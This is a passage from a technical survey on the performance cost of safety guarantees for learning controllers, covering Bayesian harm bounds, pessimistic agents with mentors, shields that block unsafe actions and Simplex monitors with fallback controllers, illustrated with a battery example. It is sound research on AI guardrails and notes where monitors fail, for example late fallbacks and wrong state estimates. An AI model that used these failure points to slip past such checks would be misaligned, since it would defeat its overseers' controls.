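Dropping the assumption altogether makes the problem much harder. Grand-Clément's lecture notes, *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), show that for general sets of models, even finding the worst case of a fixed policy can be NP-hard. The proof relates this problem to finding a route that visits every point in a network once and returns to the start. The best policy may also have to depend on the whole history of states and actions, whereas with convex rectangular sets the current state is enough.

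A compromise is to model the shared causes. *Robust Markov Decision Process* (Goyal and Grand-Clement, 2018) expresses every transition probability as a mixture of a few underlying factors. The factors vary independently, but each can affect many states at once, as the weather does. The algorithm remains efficient, and in two numerical examples its policies earned more than policies built on state-by-state uncertainty, both in the worst case and under the estimated model. Engineers can therefore avoid some of the performance lost to robustness if they know enough about the system to identify its common causes.

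Letting probabilities change over time can add unnecessary caution in the same way. Nilim and El Ghaoui would have preferred to assume that the true probabilities are unknown but fixed, since data can then narrow them down. This problem seemed too hard to solve over a finite number of steps, so they let the probabilities change at every step, which can only make the worst case worse. They proved that with discounted costs, the difference between the two worst cases shrinks to zero as the number of steps grows.

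### Deciding which models count

All these methods begin with a set of models that somebody has chosen. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) derive the set from data. They start with a list of theories, which serve as world models, and give each a prior weight. Bayes' rule then raises the weights of theories that predict the observations well and lowers the weights of the others. The true theory is unknown, but if it is on the list, its weight is unlikely to fall very far. A system that considers every sufficiently plausible theory will therefore probably consider the true one.

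Bengio and colleagues prove three bounds on the true probability of harm. The simplest applies when observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution. For each action, the system finds the theory with the highest product of weight and predicted probability of harm. After enough data, the true probability of harm is no greater than the probability this theory predicts, but the proof doesn't show how much data is enough.

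The other two bounds allow the data to depend on what the system has already done, as they would for a battery controller. Let *p*\* be the prior weight of the true theory and δ the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true harm never exceeds the largest product of a theory's weight and its predicted harm, divided by δ*p*\*. The bound is often useless because dividing by δ*p*\* can make it greater than 1.

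The tighter bound uses a plausibility threshold, α. The system ranks the theories by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the theories ranked above it. If α is less than δ*p*\*, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory is always among those kept, so the true harm never exceeds the highest harm predicted by any of them.

In the battery example, suppose models A, B and C started with equal weights of one third, and data then moved them to 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. For 95% confidence, α must be just under 0.05 × ⅓, or about 0.0167. B stays in the set because its share of the combined weight of A and B is 9%, which is above α. C drops out because its share of the total is 1%, which is below α, so the operator can run the battery at medium output and earn 85. For 99% confidence, α must be below 0.0033, so C stays in the set and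 income falls to 60. The switch between the two incomes occurs at 97% confidence. The looser bound permits only low output even at 95% confidence, so the better proof is worth 25 a year in this example.

A harm limit of 0.001 that holds with 95% confidence leaves up to a 5% chance that the true model is outside the set, where the limit may not hold. If the true model is C, medium output is four times as dangerous as the specification allows. An operator who wants the chance of excluding the true model to be no greater than the harm limit would need 99.9% confidence, and so would have to choose low output.

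### Reward and harm in the exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested their bounds in a simulated game. An agent acts up to 25 times, choosing from ten actions each time. Each action gives a random reward whose average depends on a hidden list of ten binary values, and each of the 1,024 possible lists serves as a theory. If a reward exceeds a threshold, the game "explodes" and ends, so the most rewarding actions are also the most dangerous. A guardrail blocks any action whose estimated probability of explosion is too high.

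Over 10,000 games, results depended strongly on α. When α was close to 1, the guardrail considered very few theories and rarely blocked actions, so explosions were frequent. Up to a point, the agent earned more reward by taking these risks, but under the loosest harm limit, explosions eventually ended so many games early that its reward fell. When α was close to 0, the guardrail blocked almost every action, and both explosions and reward were low. At intermediate values, the guardrail performed much like a simple average over the theories, sometimes with more explosions and less reward, and sometimes the reverse.

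The proof covers only the cautious end of this range. Each of the 1,024 theories starts with a weight of about 0.001, so α must be below 0.001 for the bound to guarantee anything, and below 0.00005 for 95% confidence. The settings that best balanced reward and harm were outside the range where the guarantee is useful. The loss was measured in a small game designed to set reward against safety, so it would probably be smaller in tasks where the highest-reward actions are not also the most dangerous.

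In the experiment, even a guardrail that used the true theory allowed many explosions when its limit was a 10% risk per action, because risk accumulates over repeated actions. Twenty-five actions at 10% each carry a combined risk of about 93%.

Bengio and colleagues list preventing excessive caution as an open problem. Another is the amount of computation required, since real systems have far too many theories to list, and finding the plausible but cautious ones would require a search at every decision. They suggest training neural networks to estimate the answers quickly, but the networks would then be part of the trusted base, and their errors could undermine the guarantee. In 2025 Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit, to develop the idea as "Scientist AI", a system meant to explain the world and estimate risks without pursuing its own goals. It could serve as a guardrail for other AI agents.

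### Pessimistic agents

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) builds caution into the agent itself. The agent ranks world models by weight, meaning how strongly it believes each one, and adds them to a set in that order until their combined weight exceeds a fraction β of the total. It then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case reward among the models in the set. With the battery's weights, an agent with β = 0.95 would consider A and B, and one with β = 0.995 would consider all three.

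Such an agent would rarely try anything new, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor, such as a human operator, who can choose an action on its behalf. The agent is more likely to ask the mentor when the mentor's way of acting might earn much more than the agent's own worst-case estimate. It always asks when every available policy has a worst-case value of zero.

In the long run, the agent's policy provably gets at least as much reward as the mentor's, and the probability that the agent asks for help provably falls to zero. The agent can also do better than the mentor. In one example, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between two actions, one of which gives twice as much reward as the other, and the agent learns to choose the better one more than half the time.

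Both results describe only what happens as time goes to infinity. There is no bound on how much income the agent forgoes in its first year, or on how many questions it asks. Cohen and Hutter explain that lost reward cannot be bounded for environments in general, because some contain traps, where a single wrong action causes a permanent loss. Both results also assume that the true environment is among the agent's models, and the calculations are intractable unless the set of models is very simple.

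Their safety theorem requires no definition of harm. For any event in a broad class that has never happened before, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the one that causes it. The agent's models include one that matches reality until the event occurs and then predicts zero reward forever. As long as the agent considers this model, it will avoid the event or ask the mentor.

This can require extreme pessimism. The probability that the agent causes the event is at most (1 − β)/*w*, where *w* is the prior weight of the model that predicts disaster. If *w* is one in a million, guaranteeing a failure probability of at most 1% requires 1 − β to be no more than one in a hundred million. The agent would then have to account for a huge number of very improbable models, including many that wrongly predict disaster from harmless actions.

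### Infra-Bayesianism

Bengio's bounds and Cohen and Hutter's agent both require one of the listed models to be exactly true. *Infra-Bayesianism*, a theory Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, relaxes this requirement. Each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions and can describe some features of the world while leaving others open. A hypothesis about the battery might specify the transformer's heat limit but not how households behave. The agent plans for the worst behaviour the hypothesis allows.

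*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025), which ARIA helped fund, studies how well such agents can learn. In one family of examples, a hypothesis recommends one action in each state and predicts nothing about the others. For the recommended action, it predicts only that a certain combination of the reward and the next state will reach some average level. The paper proves limits on *regret*, the total reward an agent loses while learning, but does not address how much computation the agent needs.

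Regret here compares the agent with the best policy for the worst case that the true hypothesis allows, not with the best policy for the actual world. An agent can therefore have almost no regret and still incur a high price of robustness. If the best available hypothesis for the battery were only that one of A, B and C was true, an operator bound by the safety limit would earn 60 and have no regret, even if A were true and high output would have been safe.

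*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, a 2026 paper, compares infra-Bayesian agents with conventional ones and, as its title indicates, reports an advantage in the worst case. That advantage does not establish how much performance an agent loses under ordinary conditions.

### Whether caution forbids everything

If adding models can only make a safety rule stricter, a large enough set may forbid every useful action. In the battery example, one more model is enough. Suppose that under model D any use of the battery has a 0.002 chance of overloading the transformer. A rule that counts every model, however small its weight, then requires the operator to switch the battery off, and the price of robustness rises from 40 to 100. Cohen and Hutter cite experiments from 2003 in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good.

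One reply is to count only the harm that an action adds compared with doing nothing. If D instead predicted a 2% chance of the transformer failing even with the battery idle, a limit on total harm would rule out every option, including switching the battery off. A limit of 0.001 on added harm would still permit low output if it added only 0.0005 to that risk. This approach doesn't help if the battery itself causes the danger, as in the original version of D. Where switching the battery off would be harmful, the baseline has to be the existing way of operating, which somebody also has to model.

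Another reply is that the system can learn which models are wrong. Evidence about the mechanism behind accidents can rule out a model much sooner than waiting for the accidents themselves. At low output, A and C predict overload probabilities of 0.00001 and 0.0008 a year, so it would take about 2,900 years without an overload to reduce the odds of C relative to A by a factor of ten. Suppose instead that their predictions of the transformer's daily peak temperature differ by one standard deviation of its normal day-to-day variation. If each day's reading is independent, about five days of readings would typically reduce the odds by the same factor.

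Learning can still fail if the rule forbids the actions that would provide the evidence. Leaving the battery idle provides no evidence about how the transformer behaves under load, so D might keep its weight forever. Bengio and colleagues also note that, under their own method, some simple theories may fit even unlimited data and still wrongly predict harm from safe actions. A plausibility threshold removes such a theory only if its weight is already low.

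A mentor can break this deadlock by taking actions that the agent would not risk. When an operator runs the battery at low output and the transformer stays cool, D loses weight and the agent can start to act on its own. According to Cohen and Hutter, Kosoy proved in 2019 that an agent with an expert mentor has bounded regret even in environments with traps, provided that the true model is in a finite set of models. That performance result is stronger than their own but relies on a more restrictive assumption.

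Asking a mentor for help can reduce the performance lost to robustness, but it takes up the mentor's time. A battery controller that decides every five minutes and asks for help with 1% of its decisions would send its operator about twenty questions a week, which is manageable. The operator would also have to answer within minutes and know which actions are safe. Mentors are less useful for tasks that nobody yet knows how to do safely, because matching the mentor's performance would then guarantee very little.

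## Shields that block unsafe actions

A shield can block or replace unacceptable actions while an AI system runs, once a world model and a limit on harm determine which actions are acceptable. It can do this regardless of the size of the neural network that proposes the actions.

### How to build a shield

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, showed how to build a shield for an agent that learns by trial and error. Their main example is a hot-water tank. The agent opens and closes the inlet valve and has to learn which water levels keep energy use low. The tank holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. To limit wear, the valve must also stay in each new position for at least three seconds. The shield takes four steps to build:

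1. Engineers write an abstract model of the tank. Water flows out at 0 to 1 litre per second, and flows in at 1 to 2 litres per second while the valve is open. The model omits the heating, which has no effect on these safety rules.
2. They state the safety property in temporal logic, a language for rules about sequences of events. Software turns it into a small state machine that records, for example, how recently the valve moved.
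3. Software combines the model and the property into a game with 602 states, in which an opponent chooses the water flows. It then finds the safe states, from which the agent can obey the rules forever, whatever the opponent does. To do this, it starts with every state that breaks no rule and removes any state where no action is sure to lead to another remaining state. It repeats this until nothing changes.
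4. If *W* is the set of safe states, the shield permits these actions in state *s*: {*a* : every state that can follow *s* and *a* is in *W*}.

While the system runs, the shield only has to look up the current state and read off the permitted actions.

The finished shield never lets the valve open when the water level is above 93 litres, because an opened valve must stay open for three seconds and could let in six litres. Opening it at 95 litres breaks no rule at that moment, so a check of only the current water level would allow it.

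The guarantee no longer holds if the real flows go outside the model's limits, for instance because a pipe bursts. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that, within the model, the shield blocks an action only if allowing it could lead to a violation in some environment consistent with the model and with everything observed so far. Any performance loss therefore comes from the safety property or from a model that is too coarse, and engineers can reduce the loss by improving the model.

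### Construction cost and run-time cost

To build the table, the software has to examine every action in every state, and each new variable multiplies the number of states. A battery model that distinguishes 100 levels of charge, 50 levels of household load and 50 transformer temperatures has 250,000 states. A second battery on the same transformer raises the number to 25 million, and a third to 2.5 billion. Looking up an entry is fast even in a large table, so the growth affects development cost and memory much more than run-time overhead.

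Engineers can shrink the model by omitting everything irrelevant to safety. Alshiekh and colleagues built the shields for their tank, a simulated car and two grid worlds in about two seconds or less each. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Pranger and Könighofer (2026) present software that connects shields to standard training tools, but they say it works only for small state spaces because it lists every state individually.

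*Online* construction avoids the full table by analysing, while the system runs, only what could happen from the current state. This moves the computation from development to run time, where it delays each decision. Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) note in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* that such methods mostly guarantee safety only for a limited number of steps ahead. A shield that looked ten minutes ahead could miss a transformer that overheats over three hours. However, an online shield can use a model that engineers or the system itself has just updated.

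### Training with a shield or adding one later

A shield can give the agent a list of permitted actions before each choice, or it can check the agent's choice and replace it if it is unsafe. Checking and replacing choices also works for an agent that has finished training and cannot read such a list.

The performance loss may depend on whether the agent trained with the shield or received it afterwards. An agent that trained without the shield may rely on actions that the shield blocks, and the replacement actions may lead to situations it never learned to handle. An agent that trains with the shield can look for the best strategy that uses only permitted actions. Alshiekh and colleagues show that learning methods guaranteed to find a best policy keep that guarantee with a shield, as long as the agent can observe the shield's internal state.

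Shields can also speed up learning, because the agent spends less of its training on accidents. In the experiments by Alshiekh and colleagues, the shielded car learned to drive around a block faster than the unshielded one and never crashed, while the unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training. Agents controlling the water tank reached the best policy with or without a shield, but much sooner with one. In the Atari game *Seaquest*, a shield that enforced rules about when a submarine must surface left the score unchanged. In one grid world, however, the agent found the shortest route only if, during training, it could submit a ranked list of three actions and incurred no penalty for those the shield rejected.

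Pranger and Könighofer trained agents in two grid worlds, with five runs for each setting. In the first, the agent earned 1 for reaching a goal and lost 1 for falling into lava, and it sometimes slipped sideways. Agents with shields that blocked actions with a risk above 1% or 0.1% earned high reward early in training and rarely fell in. The unshielded agent eventually earned a reasonable reward but kept falling in. In the second world, an adversary patrolled the grid, and the agent lost 1 if caught and 0.01 for every step. A shield that tolerated no risk helped the agent quickly learn to reach the goal and avoid capture. The unshielded agent's reward stayed low, and the adversary kept catching it.

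In both worlds, the shield therefore improved performance over the training period. But it had an advantage in this comparison, because it came with a complete model of the dangers, while the unshielded agent had to discover them.

*Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Yang and Yoshida, 2026) compares adding a shield during training with adding it afterwards. The agents cross a small grid to reach their own targets, seeing only part of the grid and not communicating. One of the two shields is strict and often forces agents to stand still. The other is more permissive because its rules depend on what the agents can observe.

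Yang and Yoshida first let two agents move at random on a 4×4 grid. Without a shield, 73% of runs ended in a collision and 27% reached all the targets. Both shields eliminated collisions. When agents could see one cell in each direction, 91% of runs reached the targets with the permissive shield but only 5.5% with the strict one. They then trained two agents on a 3×3 grid. The permissive shield gave the best results whether they added it during training or afterwards. With the strict shield, even trained agents did only slightly better than random ones. In this task, the choice of shield affected performance far more than when it was added.

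### Why a shield cannot be both safe and fully permissive

The shield for the water tank rules out any action that could ever lead to a violation, however unlikely. Many specifications instead allow a small probability of harm. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, consider two properties that such a shield should ideally have:

- **Safety:** whatever policy the agent follows, the probability of harm with the shield in place stays within the limit.
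- **Permissiveness:** if a policy already stays within the limit, the shield never changes any of its actions.

The shield of Alshiekh and colleagues has both properties if the limit is zero. Heck and colleagues prove that, for every limit strictly between 0 and 1, no shield can have both for some systems.

The example has five states. From the start state, the system moves to a left state or a right state with equal probability. In each of these, the agent chooses between an action that is certain to be harmless and one that is certain to cause harm. The remaining two states are the harmless and harmful outcomes. The limit on the probability of harm is 50%.

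| Policy in the left state | Policy in the right state | Probability of harm | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Harmless | 0% | Yes |
| Harmful | Harmless | 50% | Yes |
| Harmless | Harmful | 50% | Yes |
| Harmful | Harmful | 100% | No |

Suppose the system reaches the left state and the agent proposes the harmful action. The agent may be following the policy in the second row, which is within the limit, so a permissive shield has to allow the action. In the right state, the agent may be following the policy in the third row, so the shield has to allow the harmful action there too. But a shield that allows both harmful actions also allows the policy in the last row, which always causes harm.

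The probability of harm depends on what the agent would do in both states, and the shield only ever observes one of them. A verifier with access to the whole policy would avoid this problem, but the shield would then no longer work for a black-box controller.

One common workaround, used by Pranger and Könighofer, limits the risk of each action separately. The total risk can still exceed that limit because risk accumulates over repeated actions, as it did in the exploding bandit. With a threshold of 1% in the lava world, the agent may therefore fall in on more than 1% of runs.

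### Three compromises

Heck and colleagues propose shields that keep one of the two properties and weaken the other. Their *optimistic* shield assumes that the agent would have acted as safely as possible in every situation that did not arise. It adds up the extra risk taken along the observed path:

Σₖ Pr(*h*ₖ) · (*Q*(*s*ₖ, *a*ₖ) − *V*(*s*ₖ)).

Here Pr(*h*ₖ) is the probability of the path up to step *k*, *V*(*s*) is the lowest achievable probability of harm from state *s*, and *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the lowest achievable probability after taking action *a* there. The shield permits an action if the sum stays within the limit minus *V* at the start. In the example, the harmful action in the left state adds 0.5 × (1 − 0) = 0.5, which equals the limit, so the shield permits it. The shield permits the harmful action in the right state by the same calculation. An optimistic shield never interferes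 with a safe policy, but it can permit an unsafe one.

The *pessimistic* shield assumes that the agent acts as dangerously as possible everywhere else. In the example, it blocks both harmful actions. It always keeps the probability of harm within the limit, but it changes many policies that were already safe.

The third method builds a shield *incrementally*. It starts by permitting only the safest actions, then considers the agent's recorded choices one at a time, together with the history that led to each. It permits a choice only if the most dangerous policy the enlarged shield would allow is still within the limit. In the example, it could permit the harmful action in the left state, but it would then have to permanently block the harmful action in the right state. The order of the records therefore affects which safe policies the shield permits.

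Engineers can build this shield in advance from a log or let it expand while the system runs. In the second case, the shield blocks a new choice the first time the agent proposes it and can permit it only from the next episode. Updating sooner would break the guarantee, because the shield would approve the harmful action in whichever state the system reached, and harm would again be certain.

Heck and colleagues tested these shields on four simulated tasks with three kinds of agent: a greedy one that ignored safety, a timid one and a random one. The table shows results for the greedy agent in the largest task, in which a drone makes deliveries on a 21×15 grid. The model of this task has about 87,000 states, and the limit on the probability of a crash was 20%. A zero-risk shield permits only the safest actions. A per-action shield blocks any action riskier than the safest action by more than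 a set amount.

| Shield | Probability of a crash | Actions allowed | Checks per second | Guaranteed to meet the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.2% | 100% | – | No |
| Zero-risk | 0% | 16.0% | 2,200 | Yes |
| Pessimistic | 0% | 16.0% | 1,700 | Yes |
| Optimistic | 58.6% | 96.7% | 1,500 | No |
| Per-action | 13.9% | 91.5% | 2,200 | No |
| Incremental, from a log | 20.0% | 74.3% | 1,800 | Yes |
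| Incremental, while running | 19.7% | 73.3% | 900 | Yes |

The incremental shields allowed more than four times as many actions as the other two guaranteed shields. The per-action shield looks even better in this task but is unreliable. In a power-management task, it blocked nothing, and the greedy agent caused harm with a probability of 47.9% even when the limit was 1%.

The gain from incremental shields also depended on the agent. For the random agent in a smaller drone task, they allowed 72% of actions, no more than the zero-risk shield did. This is probably because an incremental shield permits only what it has already recorded, and a random agent rarely repeats its behavior. The share of actions allowed is only a rough guide to performance loss. Blocking a quarter of an agent's actions might not affect its performance if equally good alternatives remain, but it might prevent the agent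 from reaching its goal if the blocked actions include the only route there.

Run-time overhead was low. In the slowest test, which had episodes of 200 steps, each check took less than four milliseconds, including the simulation. Collecting the data could take longer, because in most cases the shield built from a log needed about 40,000 steps to come close to its best performance. Without a simulator, a battery controller that decides every five minutes would need more than four months to record that many steps.

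### Shields that relax as they learn

Feng and colleagues avoid listing states altogether. An expert writes the shield as a set of formulas and uses KeYmaera X, a proof assistant for software that controls physical systems, to prove that any controller obeying them is safe. Suppose a train at position *x* with speed *v* must stop before position *e*. Every *T* seconds it can either accelerate at rate *A* or brake at rate *B*. The shield permits acceleration only if

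*x* + *vT* + *AT*²/2 + (*v* + *AT*)²/(2*B*) ≤ *e*.

The first three terms give the train's position after it has accelerated for *T* seconds, and the last is the distance it then needs to stop. The formula covers every possible position and speed, and evaluating it takes very little computation.

Uncertainty about the track makes the shield much more restrictive. In one experiment, a train travelling at 30 metres per second can accelerate or brake at 4 m/s², and its controller makes a new choice every second. If the track is known to be level, the formula lets the train accelerate until it is about 177 metres from the stopping point. If a slope could add up to 3 m/s² in the direction of travel, the shield has to allow for acceleration of 7 m/s² and braking of only 1 m/s², which increases the distance to 718 metres.

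An *adaptive* shield narrows this range by measuring the slope as the train moves. Because the measurements are noisy, each new estimate uses up part of a safety budget, which limits the total probability that the shield relies on a wrong estimate. The budget was one in a thousand for all of training in the first task below, and one in ten million per episode in the others. The table gives the average reward over three training runs.

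| Task | No shield | Adaptive shield | Fixed shield | Crashes without a shield (training / testing) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on one hilly track | 8.3 | 7.0 | 5.5 | 111 / 1.3 |
| Train on varied tracks, precise sensors | 10.0 | 9.1 | 5.8 | 103 / 0 |
| Train on varied tracks, noisy sensors | 9.5 | 9.1 | 5.8 | 94 / 0.7 |
| Robot finding a bridge at night | 3.9 | 4.2 | −5.0 | 326 / 0.7 |
| Aircraft avoiding an intruder | 6.7 | 6.6 | 4.5 | 987 / 25 |

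Neither shield allowed a crash in these runs. All the agents received the same estimates, so the differences in reward come from the shields. In the train and aircraft tasks, the fixed shield reduced reward by 2.2 to 4.2 points, and adapting the shield recovered 54% to 95% of that loss. With the fixed shield, the robot could never cross the river because its estimate of the bridge's position was too uncertain.

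A stricter safety budget lowers reward. When Feng and colleagues cut the budget in the aircraft task from one in ten per episode to one in a billion, the reward fell from 10.1 to 6.0. Neither setting led to a crash, but with noisy sensors on varied tracks, a budget of one in ten led to an average of 124 crashes in training.

Shielding took 2.5% to 14.3% of training time, or at most about 2.4 milliseconds per step, in a program not optimised for speed. The five shields and variants needed 32 proofs. Software found 27 of them with little or no help, and an experienced user could complete the others in under an hour. These figures exclude the expert work of devising the formulas, which is probably most of the development work.

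### From small grids to real systems

The drone model has 87,000 states, about a third as many as the single-battery model above would have. None of these experiments shows how long it would take to build a shield for a street with ten batteries, or whether engineers could simplify the model enough without making the shield far too cautious.

A correct model is also easy to supply for a small simulated world. Pranger and Könighofer generate the shield's model automatically from the description of the grid, so the two always match. The absence of crashes in such tests is good evidence that the mathematics and the software work, but little evidence that a shield would work on equipment that has changed since it was modelled, such as an aged electrical transformer.

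A shield used in the real world also needs accurate information about the current state. The agent that played *Seaquest* learned from images of the screen, but its shield read the submarine's depth and oxygen supply directly from the game's memory. A car has no such source for a pedestrian's position, and a shield that uses the wrong state may permit a dangerous action. Feng and colleagues allow for sensor noise but assume that its statistical distribution is known.

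Adding a third agent made the permissive shield of Yang and Yoshida less reliable, even on the 4×4 grid. With two agents, each seeing one cell in each direction, the shield always had a safe action available. With three, in 41% of runs it reached a point where it couldn't guarantee that any action was safe, and the agents reached all the targets in only 26% of runs. When the agents could see two cells in each direction, the shield ran out of guaranteed-safe actions in only 2% of runs, but the agents still reached all the targets in only 53%.

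## Simplex architectures that switch to a fallback controller

A *Simplex architecture* adds a second, simpler controller that engineers have verified, and a monitor that switches to it when safety is at risk. A shield instead checks every action that a controller proposes. Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, described the Simplex design in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). In a thesis that Sha supervised, Crenshaw (2008) calls it a technique for combining two algorithms so that a system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

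For example, suppose a fast but unverified program sorts a list, and a small checker tests the result. If the result is wrong or late, a slow program with a correctness proof sorts the list again. The output is always correct, however bad the fast program is. The worst-case running time is the sum of the time limit, the checking time and the slow program's running time.

A physical system is harder to protect because nobody can discard a bad command after it takes effect, so the monitor must act while the fallback can still prevent harm. For the battery, the neural network would be the *advanced controller*, and the fallback might be a fixed rule that cuts output to a low level. As with a shield, developers can retrain the network without repeating the safety proof.

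### The states from which the fallback can recover

The monitor relies on a set of *recoverable states*. If the fallback takes over in one of these states, it can keep the system safe from then on. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, give the example of a small rover whose fallback first brakes as hard as possible. At speed *v* and with maximum braking *a*, the rover needs a distance of *v*²/(2*a*) to stop. If the fallback starts to brake after a delay of *t* seconds, and the rover must keep a margin *m* from any obstacle, a state is recoverable when the distance to the nearest obstacle is at least

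*vt* + *v*²/(2*a*) + *m*.

The rover has a top speed of 0.8 metres per second, brakes at 1.6 m/s² and keeps a margin of 0.21 metres. With no delay, it needs 0.41 metres to stop from full speed, including the margin. A delay of half a second would raise this to 0.81 metres. If uncertainty about the brakes forced the engineers to assume half the braking power, the distance would be 0.61 metres without the delay and 1.01 metres with it. Together, the delay and the uncertainty make the fallback take control more than twice as far from an obstacle, including in many cases where the network would have steered past it safely.

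How often the monitor runs has a similar effect. *SOTER* (Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) presents a programming framework for robots in which the monitor runs at fixed intervals. The monitor treats the advanced controller as a black box, so it switches to the fallback if any sequence of commands could make the robot unsafe within the next two intervals. A monitor that runs every 150 milliseconds has to look 300 milliseconds ahead, and a longer interval would make it switch earlier.

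### When control returns

According to Phan and colleagues, the fallback in the original design stayed in control until someone re-enabled the advanced controller by hand. One brief error could therefore reduce performance for the rest of a mission. But if the advanced controller took over again as soon as the system was back in a recoverable state, the system might keep switching between the two controllers.

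Newer designs return control to the network only when there is some room for error. The rover's network regains control only when every obstacle is at least 0.81 metres away. For other systems, Phan and colleagues simulate the network for several steps and return control only if the network would not trigger another takeover. The choice of rule doesn't affect safety, because the monitor can always switch back to the fallback. Desai and colleagues also require proof that the fallback will eventually bring the robot to a state where control can return, so that the robot cannot stay in the slower mode forever.

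### A basic estimate of the loss

If the fallback runs for a share *p* of the time and earns a fraction *r* of the normal value, the performance loss is

*p*(1 − *r*).

For illustration, a fallback that runs 5% of the time and earns 40% of the normal value costs 0.05 × 0.6, or 3%.

This formula assumes takeovers happen at times of average value, but they are more likely when a system is working near its limits. Suppose the battery's fallback runs only during the busiest 5% of hours, which normally bring in 20% of its income. At the same *r*, the loss is 0.20 × 0.6, or 12% of income.

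The formula also omits losses from switching, such as the time a drone needs to slow down and speed up again. It does not count opportunities lost after the network regains control. If the fallback stops the battery from charging at noon, there may be little stored energy to sell at the evening peak, even though the network regained control hours earlier.

### Drones, rovers and simulated aircraft

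Desai and colleagues measured all three cases needed to test the formula. In simulation, a drone flew between four points in 10 seconds with the advanced controller alone, but sometimes hit obstacles. It took 24 seconds with the fallback alone and 14 seconds with the two combined. Compared with the advanced controller alone, the drone flew at about 42% of the speed with the fallback and was 29% slower with the combination. If switching added no delay, the fallback must have been in control for about half the time.

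The share was much smaller in a longer test, in which the drone patrolled a simulated city for 104 hours. The advanced controllers flew the drone more than 96% of the time. With the same *r*, this implies a loss of about 2%. The short course probably required more fast turns close to obstacles, so neither figure would be a good guide to a different route.

On the patrol, the fallbacks took control 109 times, avoiding potential failures. But the drone crashed 34 times, or about once every three hours. In each case the monitor had switched correctly, but the computer did not run the fallback soon enough. Desai and colleagues expect that an operating system with guaranteed timing would prevent these crashes. The proof assumed such timing, so the scheduler is part of the trusted base.

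Phan and colleagues ran their rover from 10,000 random starting points. The fallback took over in 456 runs, for a total of 70,974 time steps. Runs in related tests lasted about 140 steps on average, so the fallback was probably in control roughly 5% of the time. Takeovers lasted about 156 steps on average, longer than an average run, partly because the fallback drives the rover in a random safe direction without searching for the target.

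They also retrained the network while the fallback controller was running, penalising it for commands that would have made the rover unrecoverable. Before retraining, the network on its own reached the target in 865 of 1,000 test runs and produced such a command in 100. Afterwards, the figures were 970 and 8. Retraining brought an even larger improvement in a simulated insulin pump, but that result is less informative because the researchers had deliberately under-trained the first controller. The pump's fallback stops the insulin, which prevents dangerously low blood sugar but would let blood sugar rise if the fallback ran for too long.

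Verifying a fallback controller can take a lot of work. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) presents a design that avoids this work by checking plans while the system runs. At each step, the advanced controller proposes a command, and an unverified fallback planner adds a sequence of commands to follow it. If a monitor can show that the whole plan is safe indefinitely, the system stores the plan and carries out the first command. Otherwise, it continues with the last plan that passed. The system stays safe even if both the advanced controller and the planner are faulty, provided the monitor and its model are correct and the system starts with a safe plan.

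In one simulation, twelve robots crossed a circle to reach targets on the opposite side. The monitor rejected ten proposals, but every robot reached its target, and no two came closer than 1.724 units, which is above the minimum of 1.7. With seven robots, a safety calculation that allowed for sensor errors or outside disturbances took 1.5 to 2 milliseconds, less than 1% of the 0.3 seconds between decisions.

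A second simulation used F-16 fighters, with the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks as part of the planner. With three aircraft, the networks alone let two of them come within 175 feet of each other. With four, the networks were much too cautious and kept the aircraft 5,342 feet apart. When the monitor was set to a minimum of 1,500 feet, the closest distances were 1,602 feet with three aircraft and 1,600 feet with four, and the aircraft made smaller detours in the four-aircraft case.

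Computing time is a greater obstacle for the aircraft. The simulation runs about 55 times faster than real time for each aircraft, so a minute of flight for 15 aircraft would take about 16 seconds to simulate one after another, but the controllers make a new decision every two seconds. If a check finishes late, the aircraft keep following the stored plan, so the system stays safe but the advanced controller has less influence.

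### Control barrier functions

A *control barrier function* adjusts commands gradually, so the system does not need to switch controllers. Engineers define a quantity *h* that is positive in safe states and zero at the edge of safety. If the advanced controller proposes a command *u*₀, the filter chooses the command *u* closest to it that satisfies

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α*h*,

where α is a positive constant. The closer the system is to the edge, the more slowly it may approach.

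For the battery, *h* could be the number of degrees the transformer is below a limit of 100°C. If α is 0.5 per hour, the temperature may rise up to 10 degrees an hour at 80°C, but only 1 degree an hour at 98°C. Raising α to 2 would allow 40 degrees an hour at 80°C. A small α therefore restricts the battery long before there is any danger, while a large α restricts it less but is safe only if the battery can cut its output quickly enough near the limit.

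Proving that such a filter is safe does not show how often it intervenes unnecessarily. *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (Altunkaya and Ozkol, 2025) argues that research on preventing aircraft from hitting the ground has paid too little attention to this problem. The paper's filter adjusts the barrier's behavior to the main flight conditions to avoid intervening too early.

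### How training affects the time in fallback

The share of time in fallback depends heavily on how developers train the advanced controller. In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) trained 880 agents with and without *run-time assurance*, the general term for monitors that override unsafe commands. Some agents learned to dock a simulated spacecraft under a speed limit that fell as the spacecraft approached. The table shows results for one learning method and a Simplex fallback. Each row averages ten agents, and the last column gives the share of steps on which the fallback intervened when it was available.

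| Training | Docked with fallback available | Docked without it | Steps with intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fallback, no penalty | 60% | 47% | 60% |
| No fallback, penalty for speeding | 67% | 68% | 0.1% |
| Fallback, no penalty | 85% | 83% | 69% |
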